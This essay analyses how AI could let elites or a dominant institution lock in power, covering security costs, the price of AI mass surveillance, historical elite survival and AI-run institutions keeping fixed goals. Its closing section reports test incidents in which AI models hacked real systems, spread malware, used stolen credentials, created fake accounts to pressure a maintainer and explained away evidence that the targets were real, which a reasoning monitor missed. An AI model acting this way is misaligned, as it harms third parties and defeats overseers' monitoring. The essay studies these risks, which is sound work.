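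Foreign rivals could also interrupt the process, and the prospect of lock-in would give them more reason to try. A ruler who seemed close to achieving it would therefore be safer if nobody else noticed. A rival that expects a bad decade may decide to wait for a better one. But if it expects to lose its last chance of catching up, the prize in Fearon's calculation becomes much larger, and even a small decline in its strength could persuade it to attack.

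## How much would the powerful have to spend to stay secure?

A ruler or owner who gets through the dangerous early years still has to pay for protection every year. If protection costs nearly as much as the position is worth, the position brings little benefit and leaves little to reinvest. The cost depends heavily on how strong the challengers are.

### What a contest costs

Economists study this with a contest function, a formula that turns each rival's spending on force or influence into a chance of winning. In the simplest version, which opens the survey *The theory of contests*, a rival's chance equals its own force divided by all the force in the contest. If you have 30 tanks and your only opponent has 10, you win three times in four. With *G* for each side's force and *V* for the prize, the first of two rivals can expect to gain

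$$\frac{G_1}{G_1+G_2}V - G_1$$

The last term is there because both sides lose what they spend, whoever wins.

Suppose you and a rival are competing for a prize worth 100, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If your rival spends 25, you can expect to gain 24.4 after costs by spending 20, or 24.5 by spending 30. Your best choice is to spend 25, which gives you an expected gain of 25, and the same is true for your rival. Together you spend 50, half the value of the prize, to decide who gets it. You would both do better to spend 1 each, but then either of you could raise your spending to 9 and expect to gain 81, so an agreement to spend 1 each would need enforcing.

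With *n* equal rivals, each spends 100(*n* − 1)/*n*². Ten rivals therefore spend 9 each, which uses up 90 of the 100, and each can expect to gain only 1.

A holder who can get force more cheaply than its challengers is much better off. Suppose the prize is worth 100, and the holder owns the robot factories and pays a tenth of what a single challenger pays for the same force. Each side then spends about 8, but the holder gets ten times as much force for its money and keeps the prize ten times in eleven. After costs, the holder can expect about 83 and the challenger less than 1. With nine more challengers, the holder would spend about 9 and still win nine times in ten.

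A holder with a ten-in-eleven chance of winning any one contest is still likely to lose eventually if the contests keep coming. If a new challenger appeared every generation, the holder's family would have about a 39% chance of surviving ten of them. If force cost the family a hundredth of what it cost the challenger, the family would spend only about 1 on each contest and have about a 91% chance of surviving all ten.

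A holder that can arm first, and openly, may not have to fight at all. Suppose the prize is worth 100, and a unit of force costs a challenger 1 but the holder only 0.1. The holder can then buy 100 units for 10. A challenger who spent 1 in response would get a chance of winning worth slightly less than 1, so no challenge would be worth making. Without the cost advantage, the holder would have to spend 100, the entire prize, on the same deterrent. This deters only challengers who weigh the costs, which a fanatic or someone with nothing to lose might not do.

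### Why the poorer side may fight harder

Hirshleifer (1991) argued in *The Paradox of Power* that the poorer side in a struggle often catches up with the richer side, because it has good reason to put a larger share of its resources into fighting. He thought this helped explain why political struggles sometimes redistribute income from rich to poor.

*The Paradox of Power* (Heley, 2022) gives the model's equations and implements the model in code. Each side divides its resources between production and fighting. Their output goes into a common pool, and their relative force determines each side's share.

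Suppose one side has resources of 120 and the other has 60, and the simple contest function applies. Each spends 45 on fighting, which is three-eighths of the richer side's resources and three-quarters of the poorer side's. They use the rest to produce 75 and 15, and split the total of 90 evenly because their forces are equal. The richer side started with twice as much but ends with the same income as the poorer side. If it spent more on fighting, it would get a larger share of a smaller pool, much of which it produces itself.

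The result depends on how decisive force is. In the simple function, a side with twice its rival's force wins two times in three. Raising both forces to a power *m* greater than 1 before comparing them makes small advantages matter more. The table below shows the results when one side starts with 1,000 and the other with 10. In every row, the poorer side puts everything it has into fighting.

| Decisiveness (*m*) | Chance of winning with twice the force | Part of its resources the richer side spends on fighting | Richer side's income afterwards, as a multiple of the poorer side's |
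|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 9% | 9 |
| 2 | 80% | 6% | 32 |
| 3 | 89% | 4% | 69 |
| 4 | 94% | 3% | 117 |

The richer side started a hundred times richer, so it loses ground in the first three rows and gains only in the last. The last row is the exception Hirshleifer allowed for, where a small advantage in force nearly settles the outcome and the poorer side can no longer make up for having less through extra effort.

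The war in Ukraine looks something like the upper rows. According to SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm institute that tracks military spending, Ukraine spent about 40% of its output on its armed forces in 2025 and Russia about 7.5%. By the same figures, Russia's economy was about twelve times the size of Ukraine's, but its military spending was only a little over twice as large. Ukraine has also had a lot of foreign help, which SIPRI counts as spending by the donors, so the larger share of output it spends does not fully explain how it has held out.

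### Which case would AI bring?

AI could make force more decisive. A side with slightly better software could copy it to every drone and hacking team at once, and a successful cyberattack might disable the other side's machines before they could be used. The leading side might also build weapons more cheaply, which would give it the cost advantage from the earlier example.

It could also help the weaker side. Cheap drones can destroy expensive equipment, and SIPRI reports that Russia itself has turned to large numbers of cheaper weapons as the war has become one of attrition. Nuclear weapons can make a country with a small economy too dangerous to attack. A contest function doesn't capture this well, because it treats force as a way to win the prize, not destroy it.

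Nobody knows how decisive force would be between armies run by AI, since two such armies have never fought a war. The answer could also be different for cyberattacks, where one flaw might open thousands of systems, than for holding a city.

The paradox may offer little hope to most people, though. The poorer side in Hirshleifer's model has resources it can turn into force. Someone with no capital could contribute only their own body and labour, which might be almost useless against a machine army. The paradox is more relevant to a middle-sized country or a billionaire with a few data centres than to an unemployed worker.

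### What countries spend on armies

World military spending reached $2,887 billion in 2025, the highest total SIPRI has recorded. That was 2.5% of world output, or $352 per person. The United States spent 3.1% of its output and China an estimated 1.7%, while Israel spent 7.8% and Algeria 8.8%.

These shares are far below the half of the prize that two equal rivals together spend in the simple contest. One likely reason is that the prize is usually much smaller than a whole economy. Under the formula, two equal powers that each spent 2.5% of their output would be competing for something worth about a tenth of one power's output. Conquering a modern country is rarely profitable, partly because much of its wealth depends on the skills and cooperation of its people.

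An automated economy might be easier to capture and keep running. If that raised the prize to one power's entire annual output, each power would spend 25% of its own output under the same formula. Ukraine, which is fighting for its survival, already spends more than that.

Today's military budgets are a poor guide to what security would cost in a world of rival AI powers, because the largest powers have mostly avoided fighting one another in recent times and have had fairly little to gain from conquest.

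### Guards, supervisors and the unemployed

Armies are only part of the cost of staying secure. Guard labour is work that protects property and position rather than producing goods. *Guard Labor* (Bowles and Jayadev, 2004) estimated that roughly one in five American employees did this kind of work.

Their very broad definition covers soldiers, police, private guards, court and prison staff, people who make military equipment, and supervisors, whose job is partly to make sure that others work. Their full measure also includes prisoners and the unemployed, but the one-in-five figure does not. They count the unemployed because the threat of losing a job helps employers discipline workers.

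The rise in guard labour depends heavily on counting supervisors. The Santa Fe Institute, summarising a later article by the same two economists, reports that guard labour's share of the American workforce has risen fivefold since 1890. But the military's share fell from 5.4% in 1966 to 1.5% in 2002. Supervisors alone made up 11.7% of the workforce in 1979, and Bowles and Jayadev acknowledge that many of them also do the productive work of solving technical problems and coordinating.

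Bowles and Jayadev also found much more guard labour in unequal rich countries, but this is weak evidence that a very unequal society needs many guards. Nearly all of the association comes from supervisors, and the comparison between countries leaves out police and private guards for lack of data. Bowles and Jayadev do not claim that inequality causes guard labour, and differences in custom may explain some of the gap. For example, they suggest that Americans may be more likely than the Swiss to call the police about a noisy party instead of speaking to the neighbour.

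Labour-replacing AI would remove most of the need for supervisors, because few workers would be left to supervise. Owners would have to check on their machines instead, but other machines could do much of that. So an automated society could be far more unequal than the United States and still employ fewer people as guards. It might need more force to protect property from people without wages, but we can't estimate how much from the existing figures.

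Cheap monitoring can quickly change who has the advantage. In the 1980s, for example, American trucking companies installed recorders that logged each truck's speed and idle time. Their drivers slowed down, as the companies wanted. Independent drivers who owned their trucks lost business, because part of their appeal had been that nobody needed to watch them.

### What China spends on internal security

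An authoritarian government might be expected to spend much more on controlling its own people. China is the best-studied case. In *China's Domestic Security Spending* (China Brief, 2018), Adrian Zenz estimated that the country spent 18.6% more on domestic security than on external defence in 2017. After adjusting for China's lower prices, he put domestic security spending at the equivalent of $349 billion, more than double the American figure of $165 billion.

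China also has more than four times as many people as the United States, so on the same figures it spent about half as much per person. Both totals include ordinary policing and courts, which any government needs, so the Chinese total doesn't show how much the Communist Party spends to stay in power. Zenz notes that it also leaves out billions spent on surveillance technology and urban management.

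*Rethinking China's Coercive Capacity* (Greitens, 2017) argues that China's rising domestic security budget doesn't prove the Communist Party is good at coercion, because how the government spends the money matters as well as how much it spends. The official budget doubled from 711 billion yuan in 2012 to 1.44 trillion in 2022, but its share of government spending barely changed, from 5.6% to 5.5%. It amounts to a little over 1% of the country's output.

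Spending is much higher where the government expects resistance. In Xinjiang, where the authorities were quickly building police stations and recruiting officers, spending rose by 92.8% in 2017. It reached 2,417 yuan a person, more than three times the average for China's provinces and regions. Zenz found that, after adjusting for prices, this was about a third more than the American average.

Even Xinjiang's figure is not enormous for a rich country, which suggests that money is not the main thing stopping governments from controlling their populations this closely. But the budget leaves out the harm to the people being controlled, and a government that had to treat its whole population this way would probably also lose much of what those people produce, though it would lose less if machines did the work.

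### The price of watching everybody

Repression has always required many people to watch, listen and read reports. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AI could make such surveillance affordable for a dominant institution, meaning one with unchallenged military and economic superiority that acts to keep it. Such an institution could assign a loyal AI system to watch each person all the time. If AI workers greatly outnumbered people, this would occupy only a small share of them. With a hundred AI workers per person, for example, it would occupy 1%.

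They supported this with computing prices from 2022, when renting eight of Nvidia's A100 chips cost about $10 an hour. They thought this was probably at least as much computing power as a human brain uses. At that price, watching one person for a year would have cost about $88,000, and watching all 8.2 billion people would have cost about six times the world's output in 2025. The available chips could also run only a few million such systems.

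Finnveden and co-authors expected the cost to fall, since the price of computing had dropped between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. At those rates, a cost of $10 in 2022 would have fallen to between $1 and $5 by 2026. One human-level watcher per person would still cost between about 60% and 300% of world output.

A much simpler surveillance system is already affordable. Patel's essay *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026) estimates that having AI check one image every ten seconds from each of America's 100 million security cameras would cost about $30 billion a year. That is about 0.1% of American output, and roughly a thirtieth of the military budget. The estimate is based on an image taking about 1,000 tokens, the small units into which AI systems divide text and images, and on good open models processing a million tokens for about 10 cents.

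Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union gives a higher price, roughly 10 cents per hour of video. At these prices, one continuous video feed for every person in the world would cost the following amounts.

| What each person's watcher does | Cost per hour | Yearly cost for the world | Compared with world output in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses as much computing as a human brain, at 2022 prices | $10 | $719 trillion | 6 times |
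| Analyses continuous video, at Stanley's price | 10 cents | $7.2 trillion | 6% |
| Checks one image every ten seconds, at Patel's price | 3.6 cents | $2.6 trillion | 2% |

The cheapest version would cost slightly less than the world now spends on its armed forces. Patel expects the price of a given level of AI ability to keep falling tenfold every year, which would cut that cost to about 0.2% of output within a year. Even if prices stopped falling, the cost would be the same small share of output in an economy ten times larger.

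The last two rows describe a much weaker system than the one Finnveden and co-authors had in mind. A model that looks at a picture every ten seconds might detect a crowd or a gun but miss a whispered plan. The estimates also leave out the cameras, the storage and the machines needed to act on what the system found. If the system wrongly flagged each person once every ten years, it would produce more than two million false alarms a day.

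A government could get around some of this by having a cheap system watch everybody and pass 1% of the hours to a human-level one. At the 2022 price of $10 an hour, the second stage would add an average of 10 cents per person per hour, or about 6% of world output, and much less at today's prices. The government would still miss anything the cheap system failed to recognise as suspicious.

### How much watching is enough?

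Finnveden and co-authors doubt that a dominant institution would need to watch everybody this closely. If its own AI systems did all the essential work and stayed loyal, it could ignore most dissent. It would mainly have to keep people from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power or settling in space beyond its reach. It could even let people change the government by voting, as long as they could not overthrow it by force.

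They are less sure about cybersecurity. If one institution ran everything on similar systems, a single successful hack might do damage that would be impossible in a more divided world. Keeping several different systems would reduce the danger but cost more, and each would need its own protection.

AI systems that the institution did not control could also be harder to watch than people, because a human-level watcher may not understand what a much more capable machine is doing. The institution might therefore have to stay ahead in AI or ban anything better than its own. A ban would mean giving up whatever the better systems could have produced, a potentially large loss that would not appear in any security budget.

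The low cost of surveillance also depends on having no serious rivals. Watching your own population does little to stop another state's missiles, and a rival state can protect, fund or arm dissidents. Finnveden and co-authors avoid this problem by assuming that their institution starts with unchallenged superiority. They estimate the cost of staying dominant, which could be much less than the cost of becoming dominant.

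### Rivals are what make security expensive

An actor with no rivals could probably keep order for a few per cent of its output, perhaps much less as AI gets cheaper, provided it kept control of its machines. That doesn't mean it would share any of the rest. Several actors with nearly equal power could end up spending most of the value of what they were competing for, unless holding territory cost far less than seizing it.

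This difference would also affect whose fortune grew fastest, because owners can't reinvest what they spend on security. If two equally rich owners both earn 20% a year, but one spends half of that return on protection from strong rivals and the other spends a tenth, the second will be about 33 times as rich as the first after fifty years. Differences in security spending could therefore change the ranking of fortunes even if everyone invested equally well.

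Near-equals would have a strong reason to stop competing. The ten rivals in the earlier example can each expect to gain 1 by competing, but each would get 10 if they shared the prize peacefully. They could sign a treaty, merge or form a cartel, though one that expected to be overtaken might still prefer to attack first. A cartel that held together could spend as little on security as a single dominant actor, and it would be just as hard for outsiders to challenge.

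## Have elites outlasted earlier economic upheavals?

The decline of Europe's landed families shows that owning the most capital before a change in technology isn't enough to stay on top. In the eighteenth century, most of Europe's capital was farmland, and this small class owned much of it and dominated politics. Industry then needed a great deal of money for factories, canals and railways, and these families had more of it than anybody else. But they did not end up owning the industrial economy, and over the next century or two they became a minor force in most rich countries, sometimes without a revolution.

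### Why landowners lost their lead

One reason is that the most valuable kind of capital changed. A good farm brought in a steady rent, but a successful cotton mill could earn far more, and its owner could use the profits to build another. Industrialists who started with much less money than the landowners soon overtook them. After labour-replacing AI arrives, the most valuable assets might also be things that today's rich don't own.

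Landowners would have struggled to protect themselves by buying a share of everything, which is what Christiano assumes a careful investor would do. Much of the growth came from new firms, and many of these hardly needed outside investors. A mill owner might take out a small loan for the first mill and pay for later ones out of profits, so outsiders had as little chance to buy in as they have with many start-ups today.

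Landowners also got only part of the gain when they did business with industrialists. A landlord knew roughly what a field would yield and could charge a tenant farmer nearly all of the surplus as rent, but had little idea what a factory on that field would earn and had to compete with other landlords to attract one. If a factory would earn 100 a year before rent and a neighbour offers a similar field for 12, the industrialist keeps at least 88.

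Even small leaks of this kind add up. Suppose owners start with all the capital and keep 90% of the growth their capital produces each time the economy doubles. After ten doublings, they would own about 60% of the total. If they kept only half of the growth, they would own about 6%. Faster growth would speed up the decline, because ten doublings take about 350 years at 2% a year but only 38 years at 20%.

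Wealth that leaked away from existing elites would not necessarily reach ordinary people. Industrialists could keep so much of the gain because many families had land to rent and very few people knew how to run a factory. In an automated economy, the gains might instead go to the AI systems that ran the factories, if the law let those systems own property.

The leaks might also stop if owners had perfectly faithful AI agents. Such an owner would be much like an aristocrat who owned 1% of the land and also had the complete loyalty of 1% of the country's engineers, managers and labourers. Those workers would have told the aristocrat what a factory site was worth, started new firms on the aristocrat's behalf and kept nothing for themselves. So the decline of the aristocracy is a good guide to the future only if owners can't fully rely on their AI, or if new firms keep growing without the owners'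 money.

It is also unclear how far the old families fell. Many heirs of the nobility are still rich, and some of their ancestors went into industry themselves. A landowner who made money from a railway had little reason to defend the power of landowners as a class, so the class could decline while the family prospered. But the noble families people can name today are mostly the ones that kept their money. Perhaps one European in fifty was noble in the eighteenth century, and hardly anybody notices the descendants who became clerks. A fair test would trace the families of everyone who was rich before the upheaval.

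### Six centuries in Florence

In 1427, short of money after long wars with Milan, Florence surveyed the property of about 10,000 households. Barone and Mocetti (2021), in *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run*, looked for the same surnames in the city's 2011 tax records. They found about 800 of the 1,900 surnames, shared by 52,000 taxpayers. They could not trace family trees, so they compared each surname's average economic position in 1427 and 2011.

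People whose surname was at the 90th percentile of earnings in 1427 earn about 5% more today than people whose surname was at the 10th. For property wealth, the gap is about 12%. People are also slightly more likely to be lawyers, bankers or goldsmiths if many people with their surname were in 1427. These results are very unlikely to be a fluke. When Barone and Mocetti shuffled the modern surnames at random a million times, fewer than 1% of the shuffles produced a link as strong as the real one.

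This is far more persistence than most research on parents and children would predict. In modern Florence, if one father earns 10% more than another, his child can expect to earn about 4.6% more than the other's child. If advantages had faded at that rate for twenty generations, less than a millionth of the original gap would remain. Barone and Mocetti found that about 4% remains, which would require families to pass on about 85% of their advantage each generation. They suggest that people moved up and down much less before industrialisation, and that grandparents and earlier ancestors may affect people's prospects in ways that studies of parents miss.

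But 4% is still very little. On Barone and Mocetti's figures, ancestors' earnings would account for less than 1% of the variation in earnings between surnames today. The 1427 survey would have been almost useless for predicting who would be rich in 2011, so Florence's distribution of wealth was far from locked in.

The true figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Some people in modern Florence share a surname with a family from 1427 but descend from later immigrants, which would make persistence look weaker than it was. But more than half of the surnames are missing from the modern data, because the families died out, moved away or became too rare for the tax office to release their records. When Barone and Mocetti assumed that the missing families had kept no advantage, the figure for earnings fell from 4% to 1.6%.

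The data also can't show what happened to the few richest families, which matter most for lock-in. Barone and Mocetti cite a study of Sweden, a country known for high mobility, which found that families at the very top passed on about 90% of their advantage to the next generation. Even at that rate, only about 12% would remain after twenty generations.

The economic historian Gregory Clark had already made the stronger claim in *The Son Also Rises* (2014) that social status lasts much longer than standard estimates suggest, and that this persistence has barely changed over the centuries. Clark followed distinctive surnames, starting as early as 1300 in England and 1700 in Sweden. Averaging over everyone with the same surname removes much of the effect of individual luck, which might reveal a lasting family advantage that one person's income would hide.

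As Barone and Mocetti report, Raj Chetty and colleagues object that distinctive surnames often belong to particular ethnic or racial groups. If employers discriminated against a minority for two centuries, people with its surnames would stay poor on average throughout, even if families within the group often changed rank. Clark may therefore have measured how slowly groups converge, which is important but is weaker evidence of whether particular families keep their rank. Later studies by Braun and Stuhler and by Vosters also failed to support some of Clark's predictions.

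### Families that lost their property

Some elites have lost much of their wealth within a few years. Before the American Civil War, about half of the South's wealth consisted of enslaved people. Emancipation wiped out this wealth, and slaveholders received almost no compensation. Between 1860 and 1870, the wealth of white Southern households fell by 38% at the median and 75% at the 90th percentile.

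*The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (Ager, Boustan and Eriksson, 2019) links census records across three generations to test whether these losses lasted. It compares slaveholders with white Southerners who were equally rich in 1860 but held more of their wealth in other forms. In the American Economic Association's *The recovery of Southern wealth after the Civil War* (2021), Boustan says that people who had enslaved only one or two others lost about 20% more than the comparison families, and that the largest slaveholders lost 50% to 70% more.

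The slaveholders' sons had almost caught up with the comparison families by 1900, and their grandsons had caught up by 1940. The 2019 version of the study reported that the grandsons had overtaken their counterparts in education and occupation, but the published version, Ager, Boustan and Eriksson (2021), reports only that they caught up.

Social connections may explain the recovery. Sons of slaveholders often married into other former slaveholding families, particularly ones that had lost less than their own. A relative with some money left could help pay for a textile mill when banks were lending little. Ager and colleagues doubt that business skill was the main reason, partly because the comparison families had been just as successful before the war.

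This is weaker evidence of elite survival than it first appears. Most planters kept their land because plans to divide it among freed people failed. They also lobbied for laws that made it harder for freed people to leave for better-paid work. And the study mainly compares rich white Southerners with one another, although nearly all of them had lost wealth relative to the North. Compared with Northerners who had been equally rich in 1860, the Southern families' sons still bore about a quarter of the loss in 1900, and their grandsons bore about a tenth in 1940.

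The measure of the sons' wealth is also rough. The census stopped asking about wealth after 1870, so Ager and colleagues estimated it from each son's occupation and county. By this measure, a planter's son could look fully recovered even if he farmed a tenth of his father's land. Ager and colleagues also cite Dupont and Rosenbloom's finding that turnover among the richest households during the 1860s was much higher in the South than in the North.

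China's Communists took the old elite's land after the 1949 revolution, and the Cultural Revolution of 1966–76 disrupted the education of many of its children. Yet *Persistence Despite Revolutions* (Alesina, Seror and colleagues, 2020) found that people whose grandparents belonged to that elite now earn 16% more than other people and have over 11% more years of schooling. The paper suggests that families passed on knowledge, skills and values, and that networks of relatives also survived.

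NBER's *Riches to Rags and Back Again* gives the example of Huang, the founder of GOME Electronics. His father inherited nothing, had no formal education and barely made a living extracting persimmon oil. Huang collected rubbish to survive as a child, but he later attended a prestigious university and became one of the richest men in China. Most comebacks were much smaller. A family that once owned much of a village has not regained its position if its grandchildren earn only 16% more than their neighbours. The old elite didn't regain political power either, since the Communist Party still governs China.

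Chinese elite families had also kept their status through an earlier collapse, the fall of the Ming dynasty in the seventeenth century. *People versus Places* (Shiue and Keller, 2025) found that they did so even though the areas with the most destruction suffered lasting harm. Its evidence suggests that the violence pushed families towards careers in the civil service, which recruited by examination, and that families who had experienced more destruction were more likely to pass this ambition on to their children.

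### What has made societies more equal

A family can keep its rank while the gap between rich and poor shrinks. The historian Walter Scheidel, who studied inequality in *The Great Leveler* (2017), said in the Stanford News article *Stanford historian uncovers a grim correlation between violence and inequality* that "violence has been necessary to ensure the redistribution of wealth" in nearly every period. In an extract in History News Network's *What Tames Inequality?*, he names four kinds of shock that have greatly reduced inequality: wars that mobilise whole societies, revolutions that transform them, the collapse of states, and deadly epidemics. Smaller conflicts have rarely had this effect. Most peasant revolts failed, and civil wars in developing countries tend to make incomes less equal.

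In *Inequality in history*, Alfani (2024) agrees that large falls in inequality have been rare. He finds only two long periods of decline since about 1300 across the Western countries with good records. The first followed the Black Death of 1347–52, which killed about half of Europe's population, and the second lasted from 1914 to the mid-1970s.

After the Black Death, workers were scarce, so employers had to pay them more. Many estates were also divided among several heirs, who often sold land they didn't need, and more people could afford to buy it. In Italy, the Gini coefficient for wealth fell from just over 0.7 to about 0.62.

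But Alfani doubts that a catastrophe is enough by itself to reduce inequality. In 1630, another plague killed about 35% of northern Italy's population, and inequality kept rising. Wages did not rise this time, because merchants who were already losing business to northern Europe cut their investment in manufacturing and needed fewer workers. Many rich families had also responded to repeated plagues by adopting legal arrangements that kept most of an estate together across generations, so a wave of deaths no longer put as much land on the market.

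The twentieth-century decline in elite wealth depended on taxation as well as destruction. The First World War wiped out 59% of the wealth of Britain's 1,500 richest dynasties, compared with 38% in the general population. Governments that had conscripted millions of workers also found it easier to justify taxing the rich, and the top rate of American income tax reached 94% in 1944–45. The financial crisis of 2008 and the Covid-19 pandemic led to nothing comparable. The richest tenth of Americans owned 67.9% of the country's wealth in 2000 and 70.7% in 2021.

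Scheidel and Alfani could both be right if great violence has usually been necessary for a large fall in inequality but has never guaranteed one. Two long declines in inequality in seven centuries are too few to establish that peaceful change can't produce one.

Both declines also depended on ordinary people being useful. Landlords after the Black Death needed the surviving workers, and governments in the world wars needed soldiers. In a fully automated economy, a plague could kill half the population without making the survivors' labour more valuable, and a war between machine armies might not require conscription. War could still ruin the rich by destroying or devaluing what they owned, as when Japan lost a quarter of its physical capital in the Second World War. But survivors would have much less power to demand a share of what was left.

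### Which advantages would still matter?

If labour had no market value, property would be by far the most useful thing a family could pass on. Even in Florence, wealth has persisted across generations more than earnings, probably because parents can give it directly to their children. Property might also become more secure, since its value would depend less on other people's work. Land prices in the Deep South had fallen by 60% by 1870, and Ager and colleagues think higher labour costs or lower productivity caused the fall. If robots could have done the work, workers' freedom to leave would have posed little threat to planters.

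Skills and education would matter much less in an AI-driven economy. The grandchildren of China's old elite did well in an economy where education raised people's incomes, and families after the fall of the Ming could turn to the civil service because the state needed officials. A habit of saving might still help, but only in families that had money to save.

With AI, the help people get through social connections would depend more on generosity. A planter's son could offer to run a new mill, so a loan from his rich father-in-law might be a good investment for both of them. If AI could run the mill better, the father-in-law would earn more by using it and keeping the profits, and any help he gave his son-in-law would be a gift.

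Trammell and Patel warn that a family that spent its fortune could essentially never rebuild it. The same would apply to a family that lost its fortune. If a government confiscated an elite's property in an automated economy, it might hold the elite's descendants down more effectively than Mao did, because they would have no valuable work to offer. Seizing power would then matter even more than it did in the past, because the old owners' grandchildren might be unable to recover and challenge whoever took the property.

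History offers no direct test of lock-in in an AI-driven economy, because every elite in these studies lived in an economy that depended on people's work, which gave families who had lost everything a way to recover. Members of these elites also aged and died, so even the most successful families had to hand over their property every few decades to heirs who might waste it.

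## How long could a fixed order last, and would its values be fixed too?

Every regime so far has either ended or changed a great deal. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman discuss four main causes: attack from outside, the death of leaders, new technology and revolt. They argue that advanced AI could remove all four, and that an institution run by AI might then pursue the same goals for millions of years.

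### What has ended past regimes

Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years because Germany lost World War II. The Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish invaders and their local allies destroyed it. Outsiders can also unsettle a regime without invading it. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier.

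When leaders die, their successors may want something different, as Franco's did, but it is unclear how much this matters. Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But the researcher Anders Sandberg has calculated that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Both could be right, because most dictators lose power before they die, and the few who die in office may be succeeded by somebody who changes course.

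New technology can change what people value as well as who wins wars. Farming let large groups live close together, which probably made people more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Judging by Svolik's figures, rulers have more to fear from their own officers and ministers than from popular revolt.

A regime that wanted to last would have to deal with all four of these dangers. If each had a 1% chance of ending it in any given year, the regime would have an even chance of lasting about 17 years. If it removed three of the dangers, it would still have only an even chance of lasting 69 years. For an even chance of lasting a million years, it would have to reduce the total risk to about one in 1.4 million a year.

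### How an institution could keep its goals

A written constitution can't settle questions its drafters never thought of. An institution could instead store its goals in a mind, such as an AI system that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the founders. If it became possible to copy a human brain in enough detail, the founders could even store copies of themselves. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

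Computers could preserve such a mind almost perfectly by keeping several copies of every digit and using the value that most copies share. If each copy has a 1% chance of being wrong, three copies reduce the chance of an error to about 0.03%, and nine copies reduce it to about one in 80 million. This works only if the errors are independent. A fire could destroy every copy in a building, so the institution would also need copies on several continents. Only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all.

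Finnveden and co-authors cite Ord's estimate of a one in 10,000 chance that a natural disaster will wipe out humanity or permanently ruin civilisation this century. At that rate, the chance of such a disaster within a million years would be about 63%. But an asteroid or supervolcano would threaten humanity mainly by filling the air with dust and ruining harvests for years, and machines with nuclear power or enough stored energy don't need harvests.

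Even a perfectly stored mind could change its values once it started working, because it would have to learn about the world, and this might change what it wanted. For each important decision, the institution could therefore start a fresh copy of the original system and tell it only what that decision required. The institution could also start many copies, give each the same arguments in a different order, and let them debate. If their verdicts depended on the order, the original goals would not have settled the question.

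Other AI systems would do the everyday work. Supervisors could often reset them to a previously tested state or use simulated crises to check their loyalty. An AI engineer might need years of experience that a reset would erase, so less experienced copies of it could review each of its designs.

If some argument kept changing the systems' values, the institution could keep the systems from encountering that argument. It could ban whole areas of philosophy, or even stop technological progress so that fewer new questions arose. Finnveden and co-authors think an incoherent set of values might survive this way. But an institution that stopped progress too early might never be able to leave Earth, which the ageing Sun will make uninhabitable in about a billion years.

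### What the argument takes for granted

Finnveden and co-authors claim that all this is feasible, not that it is likely. They assume that one institution is already dominant and that people can solve the alignment problem, that is, get AI systems to reliably pursue the goals their makers intend.

They think a dominant institution would face an easier version of the alignment problem than AI companies do. It would need only human-level AI, and since it could ban competing systems, it could use slow and expensive methods to examine its own. Its AI systems would not have to share its values exactly either. Its founders might accept a close match if the alternative was to pass their values through hundreds of human generations.

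Finnveden and co-authors think their arguments about storing goals and surviving disasters are solid. They are less sure that AI could stay aligned, because nobody can list every possible cause of drift. They are more confident that the institution could last millions of years on Earth than trillions of years in space, where it might meet aliens as powerful as itself.

Finnveden and co-authors think that if people fail to align AI, misaligned AI systems are more likely to end up ruling the world than ordinary politics is to continue.

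### How loyal are today's AI agents?

In September 2026, Anthropic published a review of four incidents in which versions of Claude broke into real computer systems during security tests. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public software library that programmers use. Fifteen systems installed it, and Mythos 5 used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.

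A ruler might find part of this review reassuring. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned task, coordinated with one another or tried to evade oversight. One of them, Opus 4.7, attacked much less often when researchers replayed the incident with clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

But Mythos 5 repeatedly explained away evidence that its targets were real, and it stopped only when researchers made the evidence unambiguous. In a simulated version of the test, it was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer Claude models.

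The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had similar trouble with Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 test runs. According to AISI (2026), in the most serious run the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. Nobody was harmed.

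Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed that run from a certain point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with between 0% and 13% for three other models. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) found that it often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people, and found similar results in other companies' models. Newer models are not always better behaved. In AISI's simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks of this kind more often than earlier OpenAI models.

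Each of these tests either turned off the usual safeguards against hacking or used a simulated setting, so the rates don't apply to ordinary use. The agents behaved more like overzealous officials than traitors. A ruler could probably survive officials like that for decades, but an institution meant to last a million years would need agents that stayed within limits even in untested situations.

Anthropic's September review is also relevant to the checks that Finnveden and co-authors propose. Anthropic found that a monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning would have missed the attack, because the reasoning led it to classify the targets as simulated. Fresh copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence piece by piece without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise a real system. This is weak evidence for consulting a fresh copy, and a reason to be wary of supervisors that rely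 on the worker's own account.

Deliberate disloyalty is harder to test for, because a disloyal AI would have good reason to pass the test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) looked for signs that four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as programmers in an AI company. It found no confirmed case, although two of the models often refused to help with the research. In an April 2026 follow-up, AISI warned that models might detect that they are being tested and behave differently as a result.

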